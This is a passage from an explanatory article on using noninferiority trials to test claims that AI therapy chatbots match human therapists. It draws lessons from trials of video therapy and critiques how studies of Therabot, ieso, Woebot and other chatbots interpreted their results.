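# Noninferiority trials and the evaluation of AI therapy chatbots

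## What "as good as a therapist" means as a testable claim

A noninferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is no more than a stated amount worse than an established one. The design suits a treatment with another advantage, such as a simpler dosing schedule or fewer side effects, for which patients might give up a little benefit. Drug developers have used it for decades, and psychotherapy researchers adopted it to compare therapy with a human therapist over live video to therapy in the same room. The newest candidates for this design are therapy chatbots, software that conducts a therapeutic conversation.

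People who build and study these chatbots often describe them as matching human therapists. In 2025 a Dartmouth College team published a trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, senior author Nicholas Jacobson called the results comparable to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy". MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* went further and credited AI bots with "as much efficacy as — or more than — human clinicians". That May, *Combining Artificial Intelligence and Human Support in Mental Health* (Palmer, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) described an anxiety program from the British company ieso as having "comparable effectiveness to human-delivered care". A similar claim followed in October 2026 about a Swedish trial of AI-written feedback for people with social anxiety, described in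 *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026). Carlbring said in Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) that it made no "measurable difference" to symptoms whether an AI or a therapist wrote the feedback.

The evidence behind these statements varies a lot. The Dartmouth team compared people who had Therabot with people who did not, then compared the improvement with results from other therapy studies. It did not assign anyone to a human therapist. The ieso team ran a noninferiority test, but against the records of similar patients in ordinary care, not a randomized group. The Swedish researchers randomized people between AI and human feedback and found no measurable difference. But Carlbring said that they had not shown that AI can replace psychologists, and they plan a larger study to test whether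 the two kinds of feedback are equivalent.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Most chatbot studies measure symptoms with short questionnaires that patients fill in themselves. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire-9) has nine questions about depressive symptoms over the last two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so totals run from 0 to 27. The GAD-7 (Generalized Anxiety Disorder scale) does the same for anxiety with seven questions and totals from 0 to 21. Researchers commonly treat GAD-7 scores of 5 to 9 as mild, 10 to 14 as moderate and 15 or more as severe. Higher scores mean worse symptoms on both questionnaires.

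In an ordinary trial, researchers assume that two treatments have the same effect and calculate the probability of getting data at least as extreme as theirs if that were true. If this probability, called the P value, is low enough (usually below 5%), they reject the assumption and report a significant difference. Otherwise they fail to reject it, which does not confirm that the effects are the same. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, points out that however large the study, one can always argue that it was too imprecise to detect a real difference.

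Suppose, using invented numbers, that patients who use a chatbot end up 2 points worse on the PHQ-9 than patients who see a therapist, and that scores within each group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5 points. With 30 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval, which is the range of true differences compatible with the data, runs from about −0.6 to 4.6. It includes zero, so the difference is "not significant", even though the data are also compatible with the chatbot being more than 4 points worse. With 400 people in each group, the interval for the same 2-point difference is about 1.3 to 2.7, which excludes zero, so the difference is significant.

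Statisticians have long criticized researchers for treating a nonsignificant difference as evidence of equivalence. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, described a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients when the reported calculation called for 1,800. It had a 5% chance of detecting the difference that mattered. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed for a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. Greene and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, examined 88 reports from 1992 to 1996 that investigated or concluded equivalence, and found that 59 had claimed it after an ordinary test came out nonsignificant.

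Some chatbot research also treats a nonsignificant difference as evidence of equivalence. In *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave young adults four weeks of cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured talking treatment that works on thoughts and behavior. A chatbot delivered the therapy to one group of 30, trained psychology and psychiatry undergraduates delivered it to another, and a third group got no treatment. On one secondary outcome, people's confidence in their ability to exercise, the researchers inferred "comparable effects" from a P value of 0.263, but groups of 30 are too small to support that inference.

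Besides having too few participants, a trial may lack assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference between an effective and an ineffective treatment. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* lists this problem alongside low power. Huang and colleagues found that anxiety, their main outcome, improved in both treated groups over four weeks, but in the main analysis neither group did significantly better than the people who got no treatment. If the chatbot and the students had produced equal results, it would have been hard to know whether both had worked or neither had.

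### Three trials, three hypotheses to reject

The way to fix the first problem, small numbers, is to change what the trial has to disprove. Let D be the average symptom score after treatment in the chatbot group minus the average in the therapist group, so a positive D means the chatbot is worse. Let M be the margin, the largest loss of benefit at which the chatbot still counts as noninferior. M is fixed before the trial.

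- A **superiority trial** sets out to reject the hypothesis that D = 0, that is, that the two treatments have the same effect. Rejection shows a difference, and the sign of D shows which treatment is better.
- An **equivalence trial** sets out to reject the hypothesis that the treatments differ by M or more in either direction (D ≤ −M or D ≥ M).
- A **noninferiority trial** sets out to reject the hypothesis that the chatbot is worse by M or more (D ≥ M). It places no limit on how much better the chatbot may be.

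In everyday speech, "as good as a therapist" sounds like equivalence. For most decisions noninferiority is the more useful claim, because a chatbot that outperformed therapists would also be acceptable. Testing either claim puts the burden of proof on whoever says the chatbot matches a therapist. A small, imprecise superiority trial fails to reject the null hypothesis of no difference, and a developer can report that result as a match. In a noninferiority trial, the null hypothesis is that the chatbot is worse by at least the margin, so a developer who enrolls too few patients fails to show noninferiority.

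Signs are confusing in this literature because papers subtract in different directions. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) subtracts the new drug's benefit from the old drug's, so a positive number means the new drug is worse. Likewise, if the therapist's symptom score is subtracted from the chatbot's, a positive number means the chatbot is worse. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) subtracts in the other direction, so its margin is negative and is compared with the lower end of the interval.

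### Reading the interval against the margin

The chatbot is noninferior only if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for D, as defined above, lies below the margin. The upper end is the worst case for the chatbot that is still reasonably compatible with the data, so even that case must be tolerable.

Here are four invented results for a chatbot and a therapist, on the PHQ-9, with a margin of 2 points.

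| Result | Observed difference (chatbot minus therapist) | 95% confidence interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.0 to 1.4 | Noninferior |
| B | 0.9 | −1.1 to 2.9 | Inconclusive |
| C | 1.1 | 0.4 to 1.8 | Worse, but within the margin |
| D | 3.5 | 2.4 to 4.6 | Worse by more than the margin |

Result A is compatible with a chatbot that is slightly better or slightly worse than the therapist, but not with one that is 2 points worse. Result B is inconclusive because it is compatible with both no difference and a chatbot that is nearly 3 points worse. Axelsson warns that investigators often present inconclusive results as support for noninferiority, which researchers call spin.

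Result C shows that the chatbot is both inferior and noninferior to the therapist. The whole interval lies above zero, so the chatbot is worse. The interval also lies below 2, the margin chosen as a judgment about how much loss is acceptable, so the chatbot is noninferior. Schumi and Wittes explain that the opposite of "noninferior" is "not noninferior", and that a large trial with a narrow interval can show a treatment to be inferior and noninferior at once.

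In result D, even the best case for the chatbot is a loss of 2.4 points. An ordinary significance test would group A with B as "no significant difference" and C with D as "significantly worse", but the useful grouping is A with C and B with D.

An interval from 0.5 to 3.1 would show that the chatbot is worse than the therapist, but not whether it is worse by more than the margin. An interval from −3.0 to −0.5 would show that the chatbot is better, and therefore also noninferior. It would not show that the two are equivalent, since the chatbot may be better by more than 2 points. Researchers can use one interval to conclude both noninferiority and superiority without correcting for multiple tests, if they set the margin in advance.

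The confidence level can also change the result. If the observed difference is 0.6 with a standard error (the uncertainty in that estimate) of 0.8, the 95% interval reaches about 2.2 and fails a margin of 2, while the 90% interval reaches about 1.9 and passes. Axelsson notes that the European Medicines Agency has argued for accepting only the 95% interval, and that researchers should register their choice of interval beforehand.

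Margins are often given in standard deviations, meaning the difference between groups divided by the spread of scores, so that readers can compare different questionnaires. If the standard deviation on the PHQ-9 is 5 points, a margin of 2 points is 0.4 standard deviations. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* describes an early trial in which students who used Woebot, a CBT chatbot, for two weeks scored about 0.44 standard deviations better on depression than students who only received information. If a therapist's advantage over an information sheet were no larger than that, a chatbot could lose nearly all of it and still pass with a 2-point margin. Trials therefore need to justify their margins, and the 2 points here are only an illustration.

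Palmer and colleagues found the ieso program noninferior to face-to-face CBT. Against CBT by typed messages, which resembles the program more closely, the result depended on which participants the analysis included. The program was noninferior among participants who followed it as planned. When the researchers included those who had not, the P value was 0.06, and they wrote that noninferiority was "approaching significance". By the rule above, that second result is inconclusive.

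In *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, Chen, Lam and colleagues (2025) tested both services among parents in Hong Kong. They set no noninferiority margin and concluded from nonsignificant tests that the chatbot was "comparable" to the nurses. Their adjusted difference on the PHQ-9 was −0.902 with a standard error of 0.672, which gives a 95% interval of about −2.2 to 0.4. The upper end is well below a margin of 2, but the trial provides very little evidence about therapy. The parents began with average scores of about 5, so there was not much depression to relieve. They filled in the second questionnaire straight after the conversation, although its questions cover the previous two weeks. All 62 people in the chatbot group completed it, against 41 of 62 in the hotline group. The hotline group did not improve significantly, so the chatbot had no demonstrated benefit to match.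 A noninferiority claim requires an upper end below the margin, but that is not enough when the comparison had little chance of showing a difference.

The word "noninferior" also means less than it seems to. The FDA states that its methods are meant to show that a new treatment is effective, "not that it is as effective as the active comparator". A company whose chatbot passes a noninferiority test has ruled out a loss of effectiveness as large as the test's margin, and should describe the result that way.

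### Which chatbot, and in whose place?

The claim must also specify the chatbot. A rule-based chatbot interprets what the user types and follows a tree of possible conversations to choose a reply that people wrote in advance. The ieso program worked mostly this way. Clinicians wrote its replies, and it used a limited amount of generated text. In a generative chatbot, a language model writes the replies. Therabot is generative, as was the chatbot that Huang and colleagues used, which ran on the older model GPT-3.5.

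A noninferiority result for a rule-based chatbot is weak evidence about a generative one, and vice versa. Clinicians can read every reply in a rule-based program before a patient sees it, but with a generative one, as Michael Heinz of the Therabot team put it, "patients can say anything to it, and it can say anything back". *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, a study by Woebot's makers, compared a rule-based version of Woebot with one that had generative elements. The 160 participants each used one version for two weeks. Neither version was supposed to be a therapist, and Woebot introduced itself to users as a self-help ally.

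Many of these products also involve human staff. Clinicians spent an average of 1.6 hours in sessions with each participant in the ieso study, and a licensed psychologist checked the AI feedback in the Swedish trial before it was sent. The results of both studies therefore apply to the software and staff together.

The right comparison also depends on what the chatbot would replace. Jacobson said that there is "no replacement for in-person care", but also that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. Palmer and colleagues cite a worldwide estimate that only one in four people who need mental health treatment receive it. For someone with no prospect of seeing a therapist, the relevant question is whether the chatbot is better than a waiting list, a self-help book or nothing. A superiority trial, such as the Therabot trial, can answer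 that, and a chatbot much less effective than a therapist could still pass it.

A clinic that wants to give a chatbot to patients who would otherwise see a therapist needs a noninferiority trial against that therapy, because the patients would be giving it up. The same applies to Carlbring's proposal to have an AI draft feedback and a psychologist approve it so as to help more patients. Those patients would otherwise have received feedback written by a therapist, and they could do worse with the AI's drafts.

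## How video therapy was tested against therapy in the room

Researchers could test video therapy by changing only how patients met the therapist. They kept the therapists, the treatment and the number of sessions the same, and randomized patients to meet the therapist on a screen or in a clinic. If the groups' outcomes differed by more than chance would explain, the video link was the likely cause.

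Stubbings, Rees and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing In-Person to Videoconference-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, ran a small trial of this kind in Australia. One therapist gave all 26 clients 12 sessions of CBT, either by video or in person, so neither group had the advantage of a more skilled therapist. Trials with several therapists can avoid the same problem by having each one treat patients in both groups. Therapists can also follow a manual for what to cover in each session, and researchers can check recordings to see whether they kept to it.

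With about 13 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval extends roughly 0.8 standard deviations on either side of the observed difference, which is too wide to conclude much about noninferiority.

### A trial with older veterans

Leonard Egede and colleagues published a much larger trial in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015. They recruited veterans aged 58 or older with major depression from a Veterans Affairs medical center in Charleston, South Carolina, and four associated clinics. They assigned 120 to therapy over video at home and 121 to therapy in the clinic. The patients were 64 on average, and 97.5% were men (Egede, Acierno and colleagues, 2016, *Psychotherapy for Depression in Older Veterans Via Telemedicine*).

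Both groups had eight weekly one-hour sessions of behavioral activation, a treatment meant to relieve depression by getting people to do more of what they enjoy or value. *Rationale and design* (Egede, Frueh and colleagues, 2009) describes the trial's protocol. Patients first record what they do each day. They then choose goals in areas such as family, work and health, break them into specific activities, rank these from easiest to hardest and plan them on a calendar. Someone who wants to repair a relationship with a relative, for example, might plan to call that person twice a week. At the next session the counselor goes through the calendar with the patient and asks how the patient felt during each activity.

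The same counselors treated both groups and did not adapt the therapy for video. They had master's degrees and at least five years of clinical experience, and they received 12 hours of training and weekly supervision. Researchers audited a fifth of the session recordings. Patients in the video group used a videophone with a 4-inch screen that showed 18 frames a second over an ordinary telephone line. Modern video calls have a much better picture, so if a poor picture harms therapy, this trial had a good chance of detecting the harm.

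Some patients were taking antidepressants. The researchers required a stable prescription for four weeks before therapy began and asked prescribers to keep the dose the same for three months if possible. A reviewer for the National Elf Service, a website that appraises mental health research, objected that any improvement might have come from the drugs. This is a fair objection to concluding that the therapy worked, but it matters less for the comparison between video and in-person therapy, because randomization should have spread the patients taking antidepressants fairly evenly between the groups.

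The main outcome was the proportion of patients who had responded to treatment at the 12-month follow-up, measured in three ways. On two questionnaires, the Geriatric Depression Scale (GDS) and the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI), patients counted as responders if their score had fallen by at least half. In a structured diagnostic interview, they counted as responders if they no longer had major depression. The interviewers did not know which treatment a patient had received. The researchers decided in advance that if the three measures disagreed, they would go with the two that agreed.

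The researchers expected 70% of in-person patients to respond and set the margin at 15 percentage points, so they would accept a true response rate as low as about 55% for video. Higher response rates are better, whereas lower symptom scores were better in the earlier examples, so a negative difference (video minus in-person) means that video did worse. Video is noninferior if the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference is above −15 percentage points.

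The main analysis was per-protocol, meaning it included only patients who followed the treatment as planned. In this trial, those were the 204 who attended at least four sessions and had outcome data.

| Measure of response | Video | In person | Difference in percentage points (video minus in person) | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDS score halved | 22.5% | 20.4% | 2.1 | −7.5 to 11.6 |
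| BDI score halved | 24.1% | 23.2% | 0.9 | −10.1 to 11.9 |
| No longer depressed at interview | 43.3% | 48.4% | −5.1 | −17.1 to 7.0 |

The lower end stays above −15 on both questionnaires, so video was noninferior on those measures. It reaches −17.1 on the interview, so that result is inconclusive. Noninferiority on two measures was enough under the trial's rule, so the researchers concluded that video was noninferior. An intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, showed the same pattern, with lower ends of −7.2 on the GDS, −8.3 on the BDI and −15.5 on the interview.

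The results would still pass with a 95% interval instead of a 90% one, since the lower ends would be about −9 on the GDS and −12 on the BDI. But the protocol's argument for a lenient threshold was mistaken. Egede and colleagues wrote that they could accept a higher risk of a false positive because it would only keep patients on the standard therapy. In a noninferiority trial, a false positive means declaring a new treatment noninferior when it is worse by the margin or more.

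### How much of the response could be lost?

The margin is a bigger problem. Only 20% to 23% of the in-person patients responded on the questionnaires, against the 70% the researchers had planned for, but the margin stayed at 15 points. A 15-point drop means losing about a fifth of the responders when the response rate is 70%, but nearly three-quarters of them when it is 20.4%. Video therapy would still have been within the margin if only 6% of its patients had responded.

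If the researchers had allowed a loss of about a fifth of the actual response, the margin on the GDS would have been about 4.4 points. The trial would then have been inconclusive, because its interval included a loss of 7.5 points. The same sample size calculation would have required about 900 patients per group instead of 100.

The GDS data exclude a loss of more than 7.5 points, which is half the margin and a little over a third of the in-person response. This is more informative than "noninferior with a margin of 15 points".

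The possible loss may be more than a third, because some depressed people improve over a year without therapy and the trial had no untreated group to show how many. Suppose, as an invented figure, that 10% of these veterans would have halved their scores anyway. Therapy in the room would then have added only about 10 percentage points, and video therapy could have lost all of that benefit and stayed within the margin.

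The researchers acknowledged that fewer patients had responded than they expected, and suggested that their patients were sicker than those in the studies behind their estimate. The interview results were more favorable, with nearly half of the in-person group no longer having major depression. The National Elf Service reviewer attributes the difference to people with milder depression, who could lose the diagnosis without halving their score. If so, the questionnaires understate how many people recovered, but the interview is also the measure on which video did not pass the noninferiority test.

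In their 2016 paper, Egede and colleagues compared the groups on quality of life, satisfaction and how credible the patients found the treatment. They found no significant differences at 12 months and called video noninferior on these outcomes too. However, the protocol set no numerical margin for satisfaction and left it to clinical judgment. Some confidence intervals were also wide. Just after treatment, for example, the video group scored 5.8 points lower on a 100-point energy scale, and the 90% interval extended to 10.5 points lower.

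### The same treatment, a different result

Gahm, Luxton and colleagues (2016), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of In-Home Tele-behavioral Health Care Utilizing Behavioral Activation*, tested the same eight-session treatment with 121 military personnel and veterans in Washington State and Oregon. Patients in the video group took part from home on a laptop. The margin was 0.50 standard deviations, or about 5.9 points on the BDI-II, a revised BDI scored from 0 to 63.

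Depression scores fell by 17.6 points in the in-person group and by 13.4 in the video group. The difference was 0.36 standard deviations in favor of in-person therapy, with a 90% interval from 0.06 to 0.66. Because the interval crosses the noninferiority margin of 0.50, the researchers could not show that video was noninferior. Video was significantly worse on hopelessness, the other main outcome mentioned here, with a difference of 0.40 and a 95% interval that excluded zero.

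This result should be interpreted cautiously. The in-person group began about 2 points higher on the depression scale, so it had more room to improve, and after treatment the average scores were only about 2 points apart. Three months later, the difference in improvement had shrunk to 0.16. The team also recorded 190 connection problems across 378 home sessions, and in 36% of sessions the therapist and patient needed a phone call to fix a fault or do some or all of the session's work. The result may therefore reflect poor connections more than the effect of video itself.

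Still, this trial could detect a loss that Egede's might have missed, because Gahm and colleagues compared average scores, which reflect any improvement. A yes-or-no measure of response counts a patient whose score falls by 45% the same as one who does not improve at all.

### What the pooled trials show

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials into a weighted average. *Comparing Video-Based and Face-to-Face Psychotherapy* (Meyer-Keirath, 2026) combined 12 randomized trials with 900 participants. It included only treatments of at least 500 minutes, so it left out the Egede trial, which had eight one-hour sessions (480 minutes).

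The average difference in Hedges' g, which measures differences in standard deviations and corrects for small samples, was −0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.33). Positive values favor video, so the estimate slightly favors therapy in the room. One Iranian trial of people with medically unexplained pain lowered the average because its in-person patients improved and its video patients did not. Without that trial, the estimate is 0.03.

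A noninferiority claim depends on the end of the interval that is worst for video, which here is −0.52. If the PHQ-9 has a standard deviation of 5 points, as in the earlier examples, this is a loss of 2.6 points. It narrowly fails the 0.50 margin that both Gahm and colleagues and a 2018 meta-analysis used, and it fails any stricter margin by more. Meyer-Keirath also reported a P value above 0.99, but it is that high because of a correction for multiple tests and does not mean the treatments are almost certainly equal.

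The results also varied between trials. A confidence interval describes the average difference across all the trials, while a prediction interval gives the range in which the true difference in a new, similar trial would probably fall. The prediction interval was −1.65 to 1.46, so video could be much worse than in-person therapy in one setting and much better in another. Diagnosis, length of treatment and the trials' risk of bias did not explain the variation, but such explanations are hard to detect with only 12 trials.

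Half of the trials tested treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, and the groups averaged about 33 people. Few of the trials were designed to test noninferiority. Meyer-Keirath rated the certainty of the evidence as low and warned that finding no significant difference is not evidence of noninferiority.

Two other reviews give more precise averages. Zandieh, Abdollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Therapist-guided remote versus in-person cognitive behavioural therapy*, combined 54 trials with 5,463 patients, including Egede's. They found a difference of −0.02 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.07, and rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate. Whichever treatment the minus sign favors, the largest loss compatible with the data is 0.12, or about 0.6 points on the PHQ-9. *Teletherapy Versus In-Person Psychotherapy for Depression* (2022) included only trials of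 video therapy and looked only at depressive symptoms. It found a difference of 0.04, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.20 and very little disagreement between trials. Dropout was similar.

These intervals fall well within a margin of 0.50, and there is fairly good evidence that video therapy is, on average, little worse than therapy in the room. But results at a particular clinic may differ from the average, and the average is affected by weaknesses in the trials it combines, including any trials in which neither group benefited much.

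The review by Zandieh and colleagues also uses "remote" for different kinds of treatment. In 25 of the 54 trials, a therapist treated patients live, for example by telephone or video, and spent as much time on them as an in-person therapist would. In the other 29, patients worked through modules on their own with some support from a therapist. In a Swedish trial of panic disorder, therapists spent an average of 35 minutes per patient over the whole treatment, all of it by email. Those 29 trials tested guided self-help, so they cannot show that therapy by video works as well as therapy in person.

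### From a new medium to a new therapist

The case for video therapy also rests on earlier research showing that treatments such as CBT work in person, since video therapy uses the same treatment and the same therapist. How much of the benefit is lost over video remains uncertain. The Iranian researchers blamed the lack of eye contact for their result, and in Gahm's trial the connection often failed.

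Testing a chatbot raises a much larger question than testing video, because software selects the replies, assesses whether the patient has understood and determines when to change course. A chatbot can follow the same manual as a therapist and still do all of this badly. Evidence that video therapy works about as well as therapy in the room therefore gives little reason to expect a chatbot to work about as well as a therapist.

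Trials that change who provides the therapy are more relevant to chatbots, and their results are mixed. *Effect of Telehealth Treatment by Lay Counselors vs by Clinicians* reports a trial that randomly assigned 277 low-income, homebound older adults with depression to remote behavioral activation from lay counselors with bachelor's degrees, remote problem-solving therapy from licensed clinicians, or support calls only. Both therapy groups improved more than the support-call group, but the lay counselors' patients had significantly less relief from depression than the clinicians' patients. Because the treatments also differed, the trial cannot show whether the provider or the treatment caused the gap. In an English trial with a margin of 1.9 points on the PHQ-9, behavioral activation from junior mental health workers was noninferior to CBT from psychological therapists. Less training therefore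 does not always lead to worse results, but both trials tested only human providers.

Another trial, which the National Elf Service also reviewed, used software for part of the therapist's work. It compared ten sessions of behavioral activation with a shorter course plus a smartphone app, on which patients scheduled and logged activities. The shorter course cut therapist time by 47%. Patients who used the app scored 2.42 points worse on the BDI-II, just inside the noninferiority margin of 2.5. But the trial had fewer than 50 people in each group, and its result was inconclusive because the confidence interval, from −2.19 to 7.03, extended past the margin.

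The guided self-help trials in Zandieh's review are probably the closest telehealth evidence for chatbots, because software or written modules delivered much of the therapy. They support products that keep a therapist involved, such as the Swedish program in which a psychologist checked the AI's feedback, but not chatbots that people use alone, because the reviewers excluded CBT without a therapist's guidance.

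The telehealth trials are still a good model for chatbot trials. Researchers can give both groups the same manual and the same number of weeks, and have the human therapist type too. The main difference is whether a person or a chatbot writes the replies. A trial that compares a typed chatbot with spoken therapy in a clinic changes the provider, the medium and often the schedule together. It can help a clinic choose between the two services, but if the chatbot does worse, researchers won't know whether the software or the typing caused the difference.

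When the same counselors treat patients by video and in person, a weak counselor lowers the results of both groups. A chatbot trial can't have this protection, so a weak counselor lowers only the human group's results and makes the chatbot look better. A chatbot that matches counselors with little experience may fall short of experienced ones, so researchers need to report who the therapists were and how much their patients improved.

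Patients in the video trials also had people who could step in when something went wrong. When the connection failed in Gahm's trial, the therapist and patient could finish the session by phone. One patient in the video group had understated his suicidal thoughts at the start of the trial and later told the staff that he was in distress. A psychologist assessed him and took him to the emergency department. The safety record of video therapy partly reflects the work of these people, so a company that offers a chatbot without them cannot rely on that record.

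## Choosing what the chatbot is compared with

Researchers who tested video therapy had an obvious comparison group in patients who saw the same therapists in a clinic. Chatbots have no equally obvious comparison, so researchers have to choose one, and their choice affects how large the chatbot's benefit looks and what they can conclude from the trial.

The cheapest choice is a waitlist, whose members fill in the same questionnaires over the same period and get the treatment afterwards. An assessment-only group fills in the questionnaires with no promise of treatment. Either group shows how much scores would have changed without the chatbot. Depression and anxiety come and go, and people tend to volunteer for a trial when they feel worse than usual, so average scores often fall even if nobody treats them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If people using the chatbot improve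 more than people on the waitlist, the passing of time alone doesn't explain the difference. But participants know which group they are in, and they rate their own symptoms. People with the chatbot expect to feel better and people on the waitlist may be disappointed, so part of the measured benefit may come from those expectations.

Researchers can also give the control group something to read. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) randomized 70 people aged 18 to 28 to Woebot or an e-book. The Woebot group did better on depression. An e-book is a weak comparison, because a student may open it once and forget it, while Woebot offered up to 20 sessions in two weeks. A digital workbook with the same CBT exercises and reminders as Woebot would be a stronger one. If the chatbot still did better, the conversation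 would be the likely reason.

A general chatbot such as ChatGPT is an even closer match. It takes up similar time, is equally novel and also responds to what people type. If a therapy chatbot outperforms it, the therapeutic design probably helps. Researchers could also limit the control chatbot to neutral subjects such as films, which would separate the effect of discussing one's problems from the effect of chatting at all.

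None of these comparisons can show that a chatbot is as good as a therapist. Showing that requires a comparison group treated by therapists, ideally a randomized one, as in the Swedish feedback trial. The ieso team's use of earlier patients' records is a weaker substitute. Even a trial with a randomized therapy group needs a proper statistical test. The scoping review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* includes a trial in which four weeks of Woebot was reportedly noninferior to a CBT group led by clinicians, but the reviewers found no effect size or significance test to support that result.

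Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, point out that earlier reviews often combined trials with different comparators. An average effect across trials that used waitlists, e-books and therapists does not measure the chatbot's advantage over any one of them.

### Did the therapy work in this trial?

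When a chatbot beats a waitlist, the result also shows that the trial could detect a benefit. A noninferiority result does not show this, because the chatbot and therapy groups would also have similar scores if neither treatment worked. A trial with only these two groups therefore provides no direct evidence of its assay sensitivity, the ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one.

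Researchers who run such a two-group trial have to rely on earlier studies in which the therapy beat no treatment. They make the constancy assumption, which is that the therapy works as well in their own trial as it did in those studies.

As before, D is the chatbot group's average symptom score minus the therapist group's, and M is the margin. B is the therapist's benefit, the average score of untreated people minus the average score of the therapist's patients. The chatbot's benefit over no treatment is then B − D. A successful noninferiority test shows that D is smaller than M, so the chatbot's benefit is larger than B − M. The two-group trial measures D but not B, because it has no untreated group.

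Suppose, with invented numbers, that earlier trials put B at 3 points on the PHQ-9 and that M is 2. A chatbot that passes then leaves people at least 1 point better off than no treatment would. But if the therapists in the new trial are inexperienced, or their patients only mildly depressed, B might really be 1. A chatbot that passes could then leave people almost 1 point worse off than no treatment would, and the researchers would have no way of noticing.

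The assumption also fails in practice. In Egede's trial, far fewer in-person patients responded to treatment, as measured by questionnaires, than the researchers had expected.

A three-arm trial, which adds an untreated group, measures B directly. The researchers first check that therapy beat no treatment, and by roughly as much as in earlier studies. If it did, the trial has assay sensitivity and they can compare D with the margin. Otherwise, they have no basis for calling the chatbot noninferior to an effective treatment, though they can still report whether the chatbot beat no treatment.

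A third group does not always show whether a trial could detect a benefit, particularly when the trial is small. In the trial by Huang and colleagues, student counselors had no significant advantage over no treatment in the main analysis, but they did among people who completed the study (P = 0.009). The researchers attributed the difference to just three dropouts, so whether the trial could detect the benefit of human-delivered CBT seems to have depended on how they counted those three people.

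A three-arm trial also costs more, and it leaves some distressed people without treatment until it ends. Withholding treatment for a few weeks is easier to justify when people have mild symptoms than when they are suicidal, and trials of this kind usually exclude people in crisis.

### Therabot and the 51% figure

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks, with daily prompts to use it, and put the other 104 on a waitlist. For the next four weeks, the Therabot group could keep using the chatbot but got no prompts.

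The average falls in PHQ-9 scores come from the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The last column shows the difference between the two.

| Time since the start | Fall with Therabot | Fall on the waitlist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| Eight weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

The publicized result was a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms, which a Dartmouth graphic dates to eight weeks. If the Therabot group's 7.93-point fall was 51% of its starting score, that score was about 15.5. From the same starting score, the waitlist group's 4.22-point fall would be about 27%. The waitlist group therefore improved more than half as much as the Therabot group without using the chatbot. That leaves 3.71 points, or about 24% of the starting score, to attribute to Therabot.

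That is still a sizable benefit, around 0.6 standard deviations of the change in scores, and it is much better evidence than the 51% because the researchers randomized people. The waitlist group's scores also fell by an average of 4.22 points at eight weeks, close to the 5 points that Heinz and his co-authors treat as clinically meaningful.

Jacobson's comparison with "gold-standard cognitive therapy" is between the improvement of Therabot users and that of patients in other studies. Each figure combines the effect of a treatment with whatever change would have happened without it. If patients' scores fell by 50% in a trial of human therapy and the waitlist's fell by 10%, the therapy would have added 40 percentage points and Therabot about 24, even though Therabot users improved by a similar 51%. If the waitlist in the therapy trial had improved by 40% instead, the therapy would have added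 only 10 points, and Therabot would look better with the same 51%.

Subtracting the waitlist's improvement in each trial and comparing what remains helps, but it works only if the trials are alike in every way that affects the result, including how ill the patients were, how researchers recruited them and how long treatment lasted. The Therabot volunteers had answered an online advertisement and were probably more open to AI than the average clinic patient. About 60% had at least a bachelor's degree. Around 27% were already receiving other treatment, including 17 people who had both medication and psychotherapy. Randomization should have spread these people evenly between Therabot and the waitlist, but it didn't make them more similar to the patients in other trials.

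The same objection applies to the therapeutic alliance, the trust and shared purpose between patient and therapist. Therabot users gave it an average rating of 3.59, which the researchers judged similar to the ratings that psychotherapy outpatients in another study gave their human therapists. Dartmouth also equated the average of about six hours that people spent with Therabot with eight therapy sessions, but that comparison gives little information about the treatment beyond the time spent.

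Without a therapist group, a trial can't estimate D or compare its confidence interval with a margin. The Dartmouth center where the researchers work draws the same conclusion in its summary of the trial by Heinz and colleagues, and recommends that future studies include an active control and in-person therapy of comparable duration.

### Kai against group therapy

*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, compared a chatbot with both group therapy and a waitlist. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomized 995 Israeli university students with psychological distress to 12 weeks of a chatbot called Kai (336 students), face-to-face group therapy (331) or a waitlist (328).

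Kai works inside WhatsApp or iMessage. It combines open conversation with exercises from CBT and related therapies, and licensed clinicians review messages that the software flags as signs of acute distress. In the group therapy, a licensed clinical psychologist taught similar techniques to about 20 students at a time in weekly 90-minute sessions.

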